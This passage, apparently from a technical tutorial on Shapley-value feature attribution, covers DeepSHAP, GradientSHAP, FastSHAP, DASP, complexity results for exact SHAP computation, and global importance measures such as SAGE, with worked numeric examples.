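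As with TreeSHAP, the running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows. The `shap` library's `DeepExplainer` accepts TensorFlow and PyTorch models, and PyTorch users can also explain the inputs to an inner layer. The SHAP manual does not list the layer types that `DeepExplainer` supports, so anyone with an unusual architecture should leave the default check on, which tests whether the attributions add up to the right total. A failure suggests that the software has mishandled some operation, but a pass is weaker evidence that the attributions are correct, since (1.33, 0.67) would also pass.

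The Rescale rule can also link separate models. Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score from another company. An applicant's score is 60 points below the baseline applicant's, and the bank attributes a change of −12 in its model's output to that gap, or 0.2 per point. If the company attributes 40 of the 60 points to late payments, then late payments account for a change of −40 × 0.2 = −8 in the bank's output. Neither firm has to show the other its model. Each can use the attribution method that best suits its model, such as TreeSHAP for a tree ensemble, but passing attributions back between models involves the same kind of approximation as passing them back between layers.

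### GradientSHAP and the Aumann–Shapley value

GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, needs only the network's gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

$$\phi_i = E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

To estimate this, the software draws a random background row $x'$ and a random point on the straight line from $x'$ to the input. For each feature, it multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the feature's values in the input and in $x'$, then averages over many draws. With a single fixed baseline, the expected result is Integrated Gradients.

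In the ReLU network with baseline (0, 0), the gradient is 0 for the first third of the line and 1 for the rest. The expected attributions are therefore 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 and 1 × 2/3 = 0.67, the same as DeepSHAP's. Each draw gives either (0, 0) or (2, 1), so the averages over a finite sample generally do not add up to exactly 2. With 100 draws, the standard error for $x_1$ is about 0.09.

More draws bring the estimate closer to 1.33 rather than 1.5 because the method estimates the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Shapley developed for games with infinitesimally small players. Sundararajan and Najmi explain its connection to the Shapley value by cutting each feature's change into many small steps, treating each step as a player, and adding up the values of each feature's steps. In the example, cutting both changes in half lowers the value for $x_1$ from 1.5 to 1.33, which is also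 the limit for infinitely small steps.

The Shapley calculation switches features from their baseline values to their full values one at a time, whereas moving along the line changes all of them together, each by the same fraction of the way. Sundararajan and Najmi note that changing them together can produce more realistic inputs. Between a black image and a photograph, for example, the line passes through dimmer versions of the photograph, while the Shapley value uses photographs with some pixels blacked out.

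The difference can be large. Consider a network that computes the smaller of two inputs as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with the input (5, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Neither input can raise the minimum above 0 alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi mistakenly give these values as 2.5 and −1.5. The table compares the fast methods on both networks, including RevealCancel, a DeepLIFT rule that treats positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately:

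| Method | $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (2, 1) | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule | 1.33, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.33, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 1.33, 0.67 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

RevealCancel corrects the attributions for the second network, where the inputs push the ReLU in opposite directions, but doesn't change them for the first, where both push the same way. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients agree in both columns but are wrong in both, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is close to the Shapley values.

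Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmarks, using synthetic data with correlated features, and expected gradients scored higher on 17. These benchmarks hide or keep the features that a method ranks highest and measure the effect on the model, so they do not measure how close the attributions are to Shapley values. The researchers also used expected gradients during training to penalize a network for attributions they considered implausible. One random draw per training example was enough because the errors averaged out over many steps.

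### Measured accuracy

Ancona and colleagues measured how far the fast methods' attributions were from the Shapley values on three networks, using a baseline of zeros. One network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to compute exact values with 262,144 evaluations per patient. The other two classified DNA sequences and handwritten digits. For these, they sampled feature orderings until the estimates converged, which took about four hours for 50 digits.

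In the paper that introduced DASP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were clearly less accurate than DASP in both the size of the attributions and the ranking of features. The test also covers DeepSHAP, because with a single baseline of zeros it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. The paper describes such methods as "fast but coarse" approximations.

DASP (Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation) estimates a feature's average contribution for each coalition size without running the network on individual coalitions. For a random coalition of a given size, it approximates the input to each first-layer neuron by a normal distribution, then passes the mean and variance through the remaining layers. It does this with and without the feature and takes the difference in expected output. In the two-input ReLU network, each feature can join only one coalition of each size, so nothing is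 random and DASP returns the exact values, (1.5, 0.5).

In larger networks, DASP treats the inputs to each inner neuron as independent, which they usually are not. It also needs up to $M^2$ network evaluations for $M$ features, although testing only some coalition sizes reduces this. In Ancona and colleagues' tests, sampling methods became more accurate than DASP, but only after many more evaluations. The original paper covers weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, and Chen and colleagues note that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP handle more types of layer.

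Chen, Lundberg and Lee's 2019 paper includes a smaller test with one ReLU and four inputs drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000. Both the original RevealCancel rule and a modified version were closer to the exact values than the Rescale rule. Such random inputs often have opposite signs, which RevealCancel handles best.

### FastSHAP

A hospital that has to explain thousands of predictions from one model can train a second network, called an explainer, to produce the explanations. This approach is called amortized estimation. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each explanation then takes a single pass through the explainer.

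Training on exact Shapley values would require computing them for thousands of rows first. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid this by using KernelSHAP's least-squares loss as the training objective. If $\phi_i(x;\theta)$ is the explainer's output for feature $i$ and $\theta$ stands for its weights, training minimizes

$$E_x\, E_S\Big[\big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

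Each training step draws a row $x$ from the data and a coalition $S$ with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel. The explainer outputs attributions for the row, and the loss compares their sum over $S$ with the coalition's value. KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each row, whereas FastSHAP trains one explainer for all rows, so training on one row can improve its attributions for similar rows.

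The attributions also have to satisfy efficiency. FastSHAP can add a penalty to the loss or divide any shortfall equally among the features:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \frac{1}{M}\Big(v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_j \phi_j\Big)$$

Suppose the explainer returns (1.2, 0.4) for the ReLU network. The total is 0.4 too low, so the correction adds 0.2 to each value, giving (1.4, 0.6). The sum of squared errors falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the attributions as a whole further from the true values, although the error for one feature can grow.

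With unlimited data and a flexible enough explainer, the exact Shapley values minimize the loss, but the minimum is not zero. For the ReLU network at (2, 1), the exact values differ from the value of each single-feature coalition by 0.5, so the average loss is 0.25. The corrected values above have a loss of 0.26. Since the lowest possible loss is unknown for a real model, a developer needs to compare some of the explainer's outputs with well-converged estimates to find out how accurate the explainer is.

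FastSHAP estimates conditional Shapley values by default, whereas DeepSHAP estimates marginal ones. FastSHAP first trains a surrogate model on incomplete rows, as Frye and colleagues did, so each coalition takes one evaluation instead of an average over background rows. If the surrogate is inaccurate, the explainer learns from the wrong coalition values. The user can choose a marginal or baseline value function instead of the conditional one.

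Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, using KernelSHAP estimates run to convergence as the reference. On the census, news and bankruptcy data, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Across all the sampling methods tested, including faster variants of KernelSHAP, matching it took about 200 to 2,000 evaluations. But FastSHAP's error is fixed once training ends, while a sampling method can keep improving with more evaluations.

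Whether training an explainer is worthwhile depends on how many explanations the user needs. The tabular experiments used 32 to 64 coalitions per row. With 30,000 training rows, 32 coalitions per row and 100 passes through the data, training would take 96 million evaluations of the surrogate. The same number would be enough for 48,000 KernelSHAP explanations at 2,000 evaluations each. Training the surrogate and updating the explainer's weights would require additional computation.

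### Image patches and noisy training targets

Covert, Kim and Lee adapted this approach to vision transformers in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022). A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. The patches are the players, and the method hides a patch by blocking attention to it, so it need not replace the patch with black or average pixels. A second transformer learns to output one attribution per patch, using the same kind of loss as FastSHAP.

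Another option is to train the explainer directly on rough estimates of the Shapley values, as Covert and colleagues propose in *Stochastic Amortization* (2024). If each estimate $\tilde\phi(x)$ is unbiased, the expected squared error separates into two parts:

$$E\|\phi(x;\theta) - \tilde\phi(x)\|^2 = E\|\phi(x;\theta) - \phi(x)\|^2 + E\|\tilde\phi(x) - \phi(x)\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on the explainer, so the noise slows training without changing the best answer. For the ReLU network, a single random ordering gives either (1, 1) or (2, 0). Both are poor estimates, but an explainer trained on them in equal numbers will learn their average, (1.5, 0.5). Training on DeepSHAP's output would instead produce (1.33, 0.67), because averaging does not remove bias.

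### Unfamiliar inputs

The guarantee for FastSHAP applies only to rows like those in its training data. Suppose an explainer for the ReLU network was trained only on rows in which both features are at least 1. For those rows, with baseline (0, 0), the exact Shapley values are $x_1 - 0.5$ and $x_2 - 0.5$, and the explainer could learn this rule perfectly. For (2, 0.2), that rule gives (1.5, −0.3), but the exact values are (1.1, 0.1). The negative value implies that $x_2$ lowered the prediction, but raising $x_2$ above its baseline can never lower this network's output.

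The incorrect values still sum to the correct total of 1.2, and FastSHAP's efficiency correction would ensure this for any input. Chen and colleagues add that the estimates vary between training runs. Disagreement between several explainers can therefore be a warning sign, but they may all make the same mistake if they were trained on the same narrow data. Running a sampling estimator as well is a safer check for unusual or high-stakes cases.

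### Networks that output their own Shapley values

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) builds the explanation into the model, so that one forward pass produces both the prediction and the attributions. Each hidden unit has only a few inputs, typically two to four, so the network can evaluate every coalition of them (16 for four inputs). With one hidden layer, the output is a sum over these units, so by additivity the total attribution for each feature is exact. These shallow networks predict less accurately than ordinary deep ones. Deeper versions predict better, but their attributions are no longer exact because, like DeepSHAP, they pass attributions from layer to layer.

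The attributions are part of the network, so a developer can also influence them during training, for example by penalizing large attributions for features that should not matter. Such a penalty changes the model as well as its explanation.

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a model that outputs one number per feature and adds them up to make its prediction. The model is trained to predict accurately and, using KernelSHAP's loss, to bring these numbers close to its own Shapley values. In the paper's experiments, the best version predicted about as well as leading methods for tabular data, and its attributions were more accurate than FastSHAP's. Although the numbers always add up to the prediction, each is still a learned approximation of a Shapley value, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, just as a separate explainer's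 output can. ViaSHAP also cannot explain a model already in use, because the user has to replace that model with a new one.

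## When exact computation is intractable

TreeSHAP can explain a model with 1,000 trees exactly in well under a second, but for most neural networks the only general exact method is to evaluate every coalition. Complexity theory can show whether a much faster exact method is likely to exist. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve, also in polynomial time, every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is #P-hard if such an algorithm could also be used to count the solutions to all those problems, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for either kind.

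### As hard as the average prediction

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that, if the features are independent, computing a model's SHAP values is as hard as computing its average prediction. A polynomial-time method for either one gives a polynomial-time method for the other.

Getting the average from the SHAP values takes only the efficiency axiom. For the patient with a fever and a cough, it is 80 − 30 − 30 = 20. For the other direction, pick a feature $i$ and let each of the $n$ other features be known with probability $q$ and absent otherwise. The average prediction is then

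$$E(q) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}\, V_k$$

where $V_k$ is the total value of all coalitions of $k$ other features. Making a feature known with probability $q$ only changes how likely each of its values is, so $E(q)$ is an ordinary average prediction under different probabilities. Computing it for $n+1$ choices of $q$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine every $V_k$. One does this once with feature $i$ known and once with it absent. The Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, so these totals are all the formula needs.

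Suppose the fever is known in the fever-and-cough tree. With $q = 0$, the average risk is 40, so $V_0 = 40$. With $q = ½$, the patient has a cough with probability ¾ and the average risk is 60. This average is half of $V_0$ plus half of $V_1$, so $V_1 = 80$. The same steps with the fever unknown give $V_0 = 20$ and $V_1 = 40$. Fever therefore adds $40 - 20 = 20$ or $80 - 40 = 40$, and its SHAP value is the average of the two, 30.

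With 30 features, this takes 60 average predictions per feature instead of over a billion coalition values. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) extend the result to other rules in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* Computing the Banzhaf value takes only two averages, both at $q = ½$, because it weights all coalitions equally. But switching to it does not make exact computation tractable for a hard model, since one can also recover the average prediction from Banzhaf values in polynomial time.

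By the theorem, exact computation is tractable for linear regression and decision trees. A linear regression's average prediction is its prediction for the average input, and a decision tree's average prediction is a sum over its leaves.

### Logistic regression

Exact SHAP values are hard to compute for logistic regression if they explain its predicted probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the model's average probability is #P-hard to compute, even when every feature is an independent coin toss. Their proof uses the problem of counting the ways to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals.

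For example, giving each number in the list 1, 2, 3 a plus or minus sign produces eight possible totals: 6, 4, 2, 0, 0, −2, −4 and −6. A logistic model with large enough weights can return almost exactly 1 for the positive totals and almost exactly 0 for the rest, so its average output is about 3/8. Positive and negative totals are equally common, so the fraction of totals that equal zero is 1 − 2 × 3/8 = 1/4. These two zero totals correspond to the equal divisions of the list, with 1 and 2 on one side and 3 on the other. Anyone who could compute the average quickly for a long list could therefore count its equal divisions just as quickly.

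Explaining the log-odds, which are linear in the features, avoids the problem. Each feature's SHAP value is then $\beta_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, which requires only that feature's average. The hardness also depends on weights with many digits. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for linear yes-or-no classifiers that is fast when the weights are small whole numbers. Thirty yes-or-no features have over a billion combinations, but if the weights are whole numbers between −100 and 100, the weighted sum can take at most 6,001 values. An algorithm can track those sums instead of the combinations.

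### Logical circuits

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, study classifiers built from AND, OR and NOT gates. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing SHAP scores when the features are independent and the circuit is deterministic and decomposable. Deterministic means that no two inputs to an OR gate can be true together, and decomposable means that no two inputs to an AND gate share any features.

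Their example is a circuit that screens conference papers. It accepts a paper that follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or, lacking one, has both a new framework and nice applications. If each feature is independently present with probability ½, the probability of acceptance is ½ × (½ + ½ × ½ × ½) = 5/16. Probabilities add at the OR because its alternatives exclude each other, and multiply at the ANDs because their parts are independent. For a paper with everything except a deep result, the SHAP values are 23/64 for following the guidelines, 15/64 each for the framework and the applications, and −9/64 for the missing result.

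Decision trees are a special case of deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits, which can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree. Computing exact SHAP scores becomes #P-hard if either determinism or decomposability is dropped. If decomposability alone were enough, exact scores would be easy to compute for every Boolean circuit, because any circuit can be quickly rewritten without AND gates, which makes it decomposable.

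### Dependent features

When features are dependent, SHAP values under the conditional value function can be hard to compute even if the average prediction is easy to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this with a model that returns one of its features. The data follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which the other features all depend on that feature and are independent of each other given its value. The average prediction and the value of any single coalition are easy to compute, but computing the exact SHAP values is NP-hard.

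The same difficulty arises when the distribution is a table of data. Computing the SHAP values is #P-hard, even though a single pass through the rows gives any coalition's conditional value. Each coalition has its own matching rows and its own count to divide by, so a few averages no longer determine the totals $V_k$. It is therefore unlikely that anyone will find a polynomial-time correction that makes path-dependent TreeSHAP return exact conditional values.

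*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, by Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), compares the three value functions. The most general distributions it covers are hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from one feature to the next and determines how likely each value is. A patient's daily readings might depend in this way on whether the patient is ill that day. Independent features and finite tables of data are both special cases. "Hard" in the table means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false:

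| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, hidden Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that adds or averages | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that votes | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
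| Recurrent network with ReLUs | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

For the first three models, marginal values remain easy to compute because the known features do not affect how the absent ones are drawn. Every coalition uses the same distribution, and an algorithm can work through the features one at a time while tracking the hidden state. An analyst could therefore replace a finite set of background rows with a fitted hidden Markov model and still get exact marginal values in polynomial time. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that, with enough parallel processors, the computation time for these models grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, even for a broader class of distributions.

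### Adding trees and counting votes

TreeSHAP can explain a sum of trees one tree at a time, but a majority vote applies a threshold to the sum, and explaining the result can be as hard as solving a difficult logical problem. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into an ensemble.

A formula with two clauses, "$a$ or $b$" and "not both $a$ and $b$", can be turned into a majority vote of three trees. Two of the trees check one clause each and vote yes only if that clause holds and an extra feature, $c$, is on. The third tree always votes no, so the majority is yes only if $c$ is on and both clauses hold. The input to be explained has all three features on, and the baseline has all three off. Feature $c$ changes the majority vote when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ comes before it, which happens in a third of the orders, so its SHAP value is 1/3.

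A formula with $m$ clauses needs $m$ trees of this kind and $m-1$ trees that always vote no. Each coalition of the other features corresponds to a different combination of true and false, and the SHAP value of $c$ is positive only if at least one combination satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even with only three variables per clause. If the ensemble reported the share of yes votes instead, the SHAP value of $c$ in the small example would be (2/3 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 4/9, and the calculation would not require checking whether both clauses can be true together.

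Exact SHAP values are easy to compute for XGBoost's log-odds and scikit-learn's averaged probabilities, but hard to compute for the same models' final yes-or-no labels. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found the same gap for generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. If every feature has a short, fixed list of possible values, SHAP values for the sum can be computed in polynomial time, but computing them for a yes-or-no decision based on the sum is #P-hard.

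*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* proves that computing exact Shapley values for a voting ensemble of trees stays #P-hard even when every tree is below a fixed size, but takes polynomial time for independent features when the number of trees is fixed. An algorithm can then go through every combination of one leaf per tree, because each combination determines all the votes. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, whereas 100 such trees have $64^{100}$. Exact values are therefore easier to compute for a few deep trees than for many shallow ones.

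### Neural networks

Computing exact SHAP values for neural networks is hard even with the baseline value function, the simplest of the three. The proof relies on the difficulty of deciding whether a party in a vote has any power. Suppose three parties have 26 seats each, a fourth has 22, and a motion needs 51 votes. Any two of the larger parties can pass it, but one larger party can't, even with the fourth party's support, so the fourth party never affects the outcome. Identifying such powerless parties is hard when there are many parties. A neural network can compute the result of the vote from one input per party, and a party's SHAP value then shows whether it has any power.

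*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* examines what makes SHAP hard to compute for binarized networks, whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1. Marginal SHAP values are hard to compute even with a single hidden layer, so making a network shallower does not solve the problem. Limiting its width works better, but few useful networks are narrow enough. The computing time includes a factor of $R^W$, where $W$ is the number of neurons in the widest layer and $R$ is the threshold for switching a neuron on. For $R = 10$, this factor is 1,000 at a width of 3 and $10^{30}$ at a width of 30.

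### What hardness means for sampling

These theorems concern exact values for the hardest models of each type as the number of features grows. They do not rule out good estimates, but whether those are possible depends on how one measures the error.

Arenas and colleagues study whether SHAP values can be estimated to within a small relative error, such as 10% of the true value, for rules that accept an input if it meets every condition on at least one of several lists. Fast randomized methods can estimate the number of inputs such a rule accepts this accurately, but none can do the same for its SHAP values unless NP = RP, which most researchers think is false. The reason is that we can add a feature $x$ to any such rule, so that the new rule accepts an input if the original rule accepts it or $x$ is on. When $x$ is on, its SHAP value is zero if the original rule accepts every input, and positive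 otherwise. An estimate within 10% of the true value is zero only when the true value is zero, so the method could solve the hard problem of deciding whether the original rule accepts every input.

The result holds even for rules whose lists each have at most two conditions, none of them negative. Arenas and colleagues also prove that, under similar assumptions, no fast randomized method can reliably determine which of two features has the larger SHAP value for every rule without negative conditions.

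Sampling feature orderings instead controls additive error, for example by keeping an estimate within 0.01 of the true value, and these theorems do not rule that out. Suppose a model returns 1 if a patient has at least one of 31 symptoms, each with probability ½. For a patient with all of them, every symptom has a SHAP value of about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$, so an estimate of zero is well within 0.01 of the true value. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that accuracy with about 74,000 orderings, but would require more than $10^{24}$ to guarantee a relative error of 10%.

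For most explanations, the additive guarantee is the useful one, because it doesn't matter whether a symptom contributed $10^{-11}$ or nothing. It can distinguish a SHAP value of 0.30 from one of 0.20, but not two nearly equal values. It also helps little when 1,000 features share a total of 1, since their average SHAP value is only 0.001. The guarantee assumes that one can compute the coalition values or draw unbiased samples of them. For conditional values, sampling more orderings doesn't correct an error in the estimated feature distribution.

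### Provable bounds

Even when exact computation is hard in the worst case, a particular network may be easy to explain. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on marginal SHAP values. The method divides the coalitions into groups and uses neural-network verification techniques to find the smallest and largest amounts a feature could add to any coalition in a group. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits a group according to whether some other feature is known.

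For the network $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (2, 1), with a baseline of zeros, $x_1$ adds between 1 and 2 to the output, so its SHAP value must be in that range. Splitting the coalitions by whether they include $x_2$ leaves one in each group, and $x_1$ adds exactly 1 without $x_2$ and exactly 2 with it. Each group has half the weight, so the SHAP value is 1.5. Larger networks need far more groups, but a group can be left unsplit if the network is linear, or nearly so, across its coalitions. For a fully linear model, the method needs no splits.

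The running time is still exponential in the worst case, but in experiments Boetius and colleagues handled far larger sets of coalitions than earlier exact methods for neural networks could. A user can also stop early, because the order of two features is proven once the lower bound for one exceeds the upper bound for the other. Researchers could use the bounds to test estimators such as OddSHAP on neural networks with too many features to evaluate every coalition.

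## From single predictions to whole-model importance

A hospital may also want to know which features its risk model relies on across all patients. The usual approach is to explain many rows and average the size of each feature's SHAP values, ignoring their signs. For $n$ explained rows, the mean absolute SHAP of feature $i$ is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|$$

In the fever-and-cough tree, fever's SHAP values for the four kinds of patient are 30, 10, −30 and −10, so its mean absolute SHAP is 20 points. Cough has the same four values in a different order and also scores 20. Averaging the signed values would give zero for both features. Marzouk and colleagues nevertheless define whole-model SHAP as the signed average, and prove that its baseline and marginal versions can be computed in polynomial time for tree ensembles that add their outputs. With the conditional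 value function, the signed average over the data distribution is zero for every feature of any model.

### Reading the SHAP plots

A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values doesn't show the direction or spread of a feature's effects. A summary plot, or beeswarm plot, shows both. Each feature has a row, and the rows are ordered by mean absolute SHAP value, with the largest at the top. Each dot is one case. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour runs from blue for low feature values to red for high ones. Dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values.

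Lundberg and colleagues drew this plot for a mortality model trained on 9,932 people in a US health survey who were followed for up to 20 years. Age ranked first, and its colours changed smoothly as the SHAP values rose. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority of people with high readings, who formed a long tail to the right. An average can hide such a group, because a feature that adds 40 points for one patient in 100 and nothing for the rest averages only 0.4 points, less than a feature that moves every prediction by 1 point.

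A dependence plot covers one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the mortality model, people with the same blood pressure had different SHAP values for it. Colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people. This vertical spread can come only from interactions if the SHAP values use the marginal value function, but correlation between features can also produce it if they use the conditional one. For example, in the earlier model that returns $x_1$, the conditional SHAP value of $x_1$ depended on $x_2$ as well.

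### Gain, split count and permutation importance

Tree packages offered importance scores, including gain and split count, before SHAP. Gain is the total reduction in training error from all splits on a feature, and split count is the number of those splits. Permutation importance, which works for any model, is the increase in test error after shuffling one feature's column in the test data.

The table shows all four measures for Model A, the original tree, and Model B, which adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough. The true risks are assumed to equal the predictions, and error is mean squared error. The split counts are for Lundberg and colleagues' version of the trees, in which both branches split again.

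| Measure | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Gain and split count are inconsistent in the same way as the Saabas method. They give cough a lower score when the model depends on it more. Mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance both rise for cough and stay the same for fever.

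### SAGE

Permutation importance measures accuracy, but it removes only one feature at a time. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), which divides a model's predictive performance among its features. If $\ell$ is a loss function, such as squared error, and $Y$ is the true outcome, the value of a coalition is

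$$v(S) = E\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - E\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

Here $f_S$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. The value is therefore the fall in expected loss from knowing those features. SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game, and they add up to the model's whole improvement over always predicting its average. The sampling algorithm works as follows:

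1. Draw a random row with its true outcome, and a random feature order.
2. Start from the average prediction and compute its loss.
3. Add the features one at a time. After each, fill the absent features from background data, average the predictions and compute the new loss.
4. Credit each fall in loss to the feature just added.
5. Repeat with new rows and orders, and average each feature's credits.

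With $n$ draws, $M$ features and $B$ background rows, SAGE takes about $nMB$ model evaluations. For 10,000 draws, 16 features and 512 background rows, that is about 82 million. An alternative is to compute SHAP values of the loss for every row and average them, but in Covert and colleagues' tests this took 100 to 10,000 times as many evaluations. SAGE needs fewer because it spreads the sampling over many rows and does not need an accurate explanation of any single row.

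Having too few background rows distorts the credits, and more draws do not correct this. With squared loss, averaging $B$ random predictions adds their variance divided by $B$ to the expected loss. The credits also depend on the value function. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional expectations, under which perfectly correlated features get equal values, but their algorithm fills absent features from the marginal distribution, which gives zero to any feature the model ignores.

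### A feature that moves predictions and harms accuracy

Let the target be $x_1$, and let a badly trained model predict $x_1 + x_2$, where the two features are independent and standard normal. The SHAP values for a row are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$, so both features have a mean absolute SHAP of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. SAGE uses the losses instead:

| Known features | Expected prediction | Expected squared loss | Value |
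|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| Both | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 0 |

In either order, adding $x_1$ lowers the loss by 1 and adding $x_2$ raises it by 1, so the SAGE values are +1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. They add up to zero because the model is no more accurate than its average prediction. Unlike mean absolute SHAP, which measures how much a feature moves the output, SAGE measures how much it helps accuracy. Permutation importance gives 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The score of 0 doesn't reflect that $x_2$ makes the model less accurate, because shuffling $x_2$ only replaces its noise with equally large noise.

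SAGE can help monitor a deployed model if the true outcomes are available. Covert and colleagues corrupted one feature at a time in a bank's marketing data, for instance by recording call lengths in seconds instead of minutes. The corrupted feature's SAGE value changed visibly, which pointed to the cause of the drop in accuracy.

### Dividing R² and variance

Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression values, an older relative of SAGE, define a coalition's value as the $R^2$ of a regression refitted on those features alone. Shapley effects, from the field of sensitivity analysis, divide the variance of the model's output and do not use the true outcome. Their value function is $v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[f(X) \mid X_S]\big)$. The same two-feature example separates all these measures:

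| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shapley effects | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE with squared loss | 1 | −1 |
| Regression values | 1 | 0 |

The regression values describe the data, because refitting removes the model's mistake. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE values computed with squared loss equal the Shapley effects if the model always predicts the true expected outcome.

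Refitting a model for every coalition is rarely practical. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, divide the $R^2$ of a boosted tree ensemble without refitting or sampling. Squared error depends on the prediction $\hat y$ and its square, so for a row with outcome $y$, feature $i$ gets credit of

$$2y\,\phi_i(\hat y) - \phi_i(\hat y^2)$$

The software adds these credits over all rows and divides by the total sum of squares. TreeSHAP supplies the first term. The algorithm computes the second by going through pairs of leaves, which takes time proportional to $L^2D^2$ per row for a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $D$.

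For an ensemble, qshap goes through the trees in training order and divides among the columns each tree's reduction of the error left by the earlier trees. The results add up to the model's $R^2$, but they are not always the Shapley values of the whole ensemble. Suppose two columns are identical, every outcome is 2 or −2, and each of two trees predicts half of the outcome from a different column. The first tree cuts the squared error from 4 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0, so the first tree's column gets 0.75 and the second's gets 0.25. Applying the Shapley value to the error of the whole ensemble, with the same path-dependent filling, gives each column 0.5.

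### Choosing which features to keep

Analysts often discard features with a small mean absolute SHAP. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this can be unsafe with marginal values, even when the score is exactly zero. A small case is the model $f = x_1(1 - 6x_2)$ with three equally common rows:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
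|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, adding $x_1$ first changes the expected output from 0 to −1, because a third of the background rows have $x_2 = 1$ and the model returns −5 when that value is combined with the first row's $x_1$. This combination never occurs in the data. Adding $x_1$ second changes the output from 0 to 1, so the two contributions cancel. An analyst who discarded $x_1$ could not tell the first two rows apart, because they have the same value of $x_2$.

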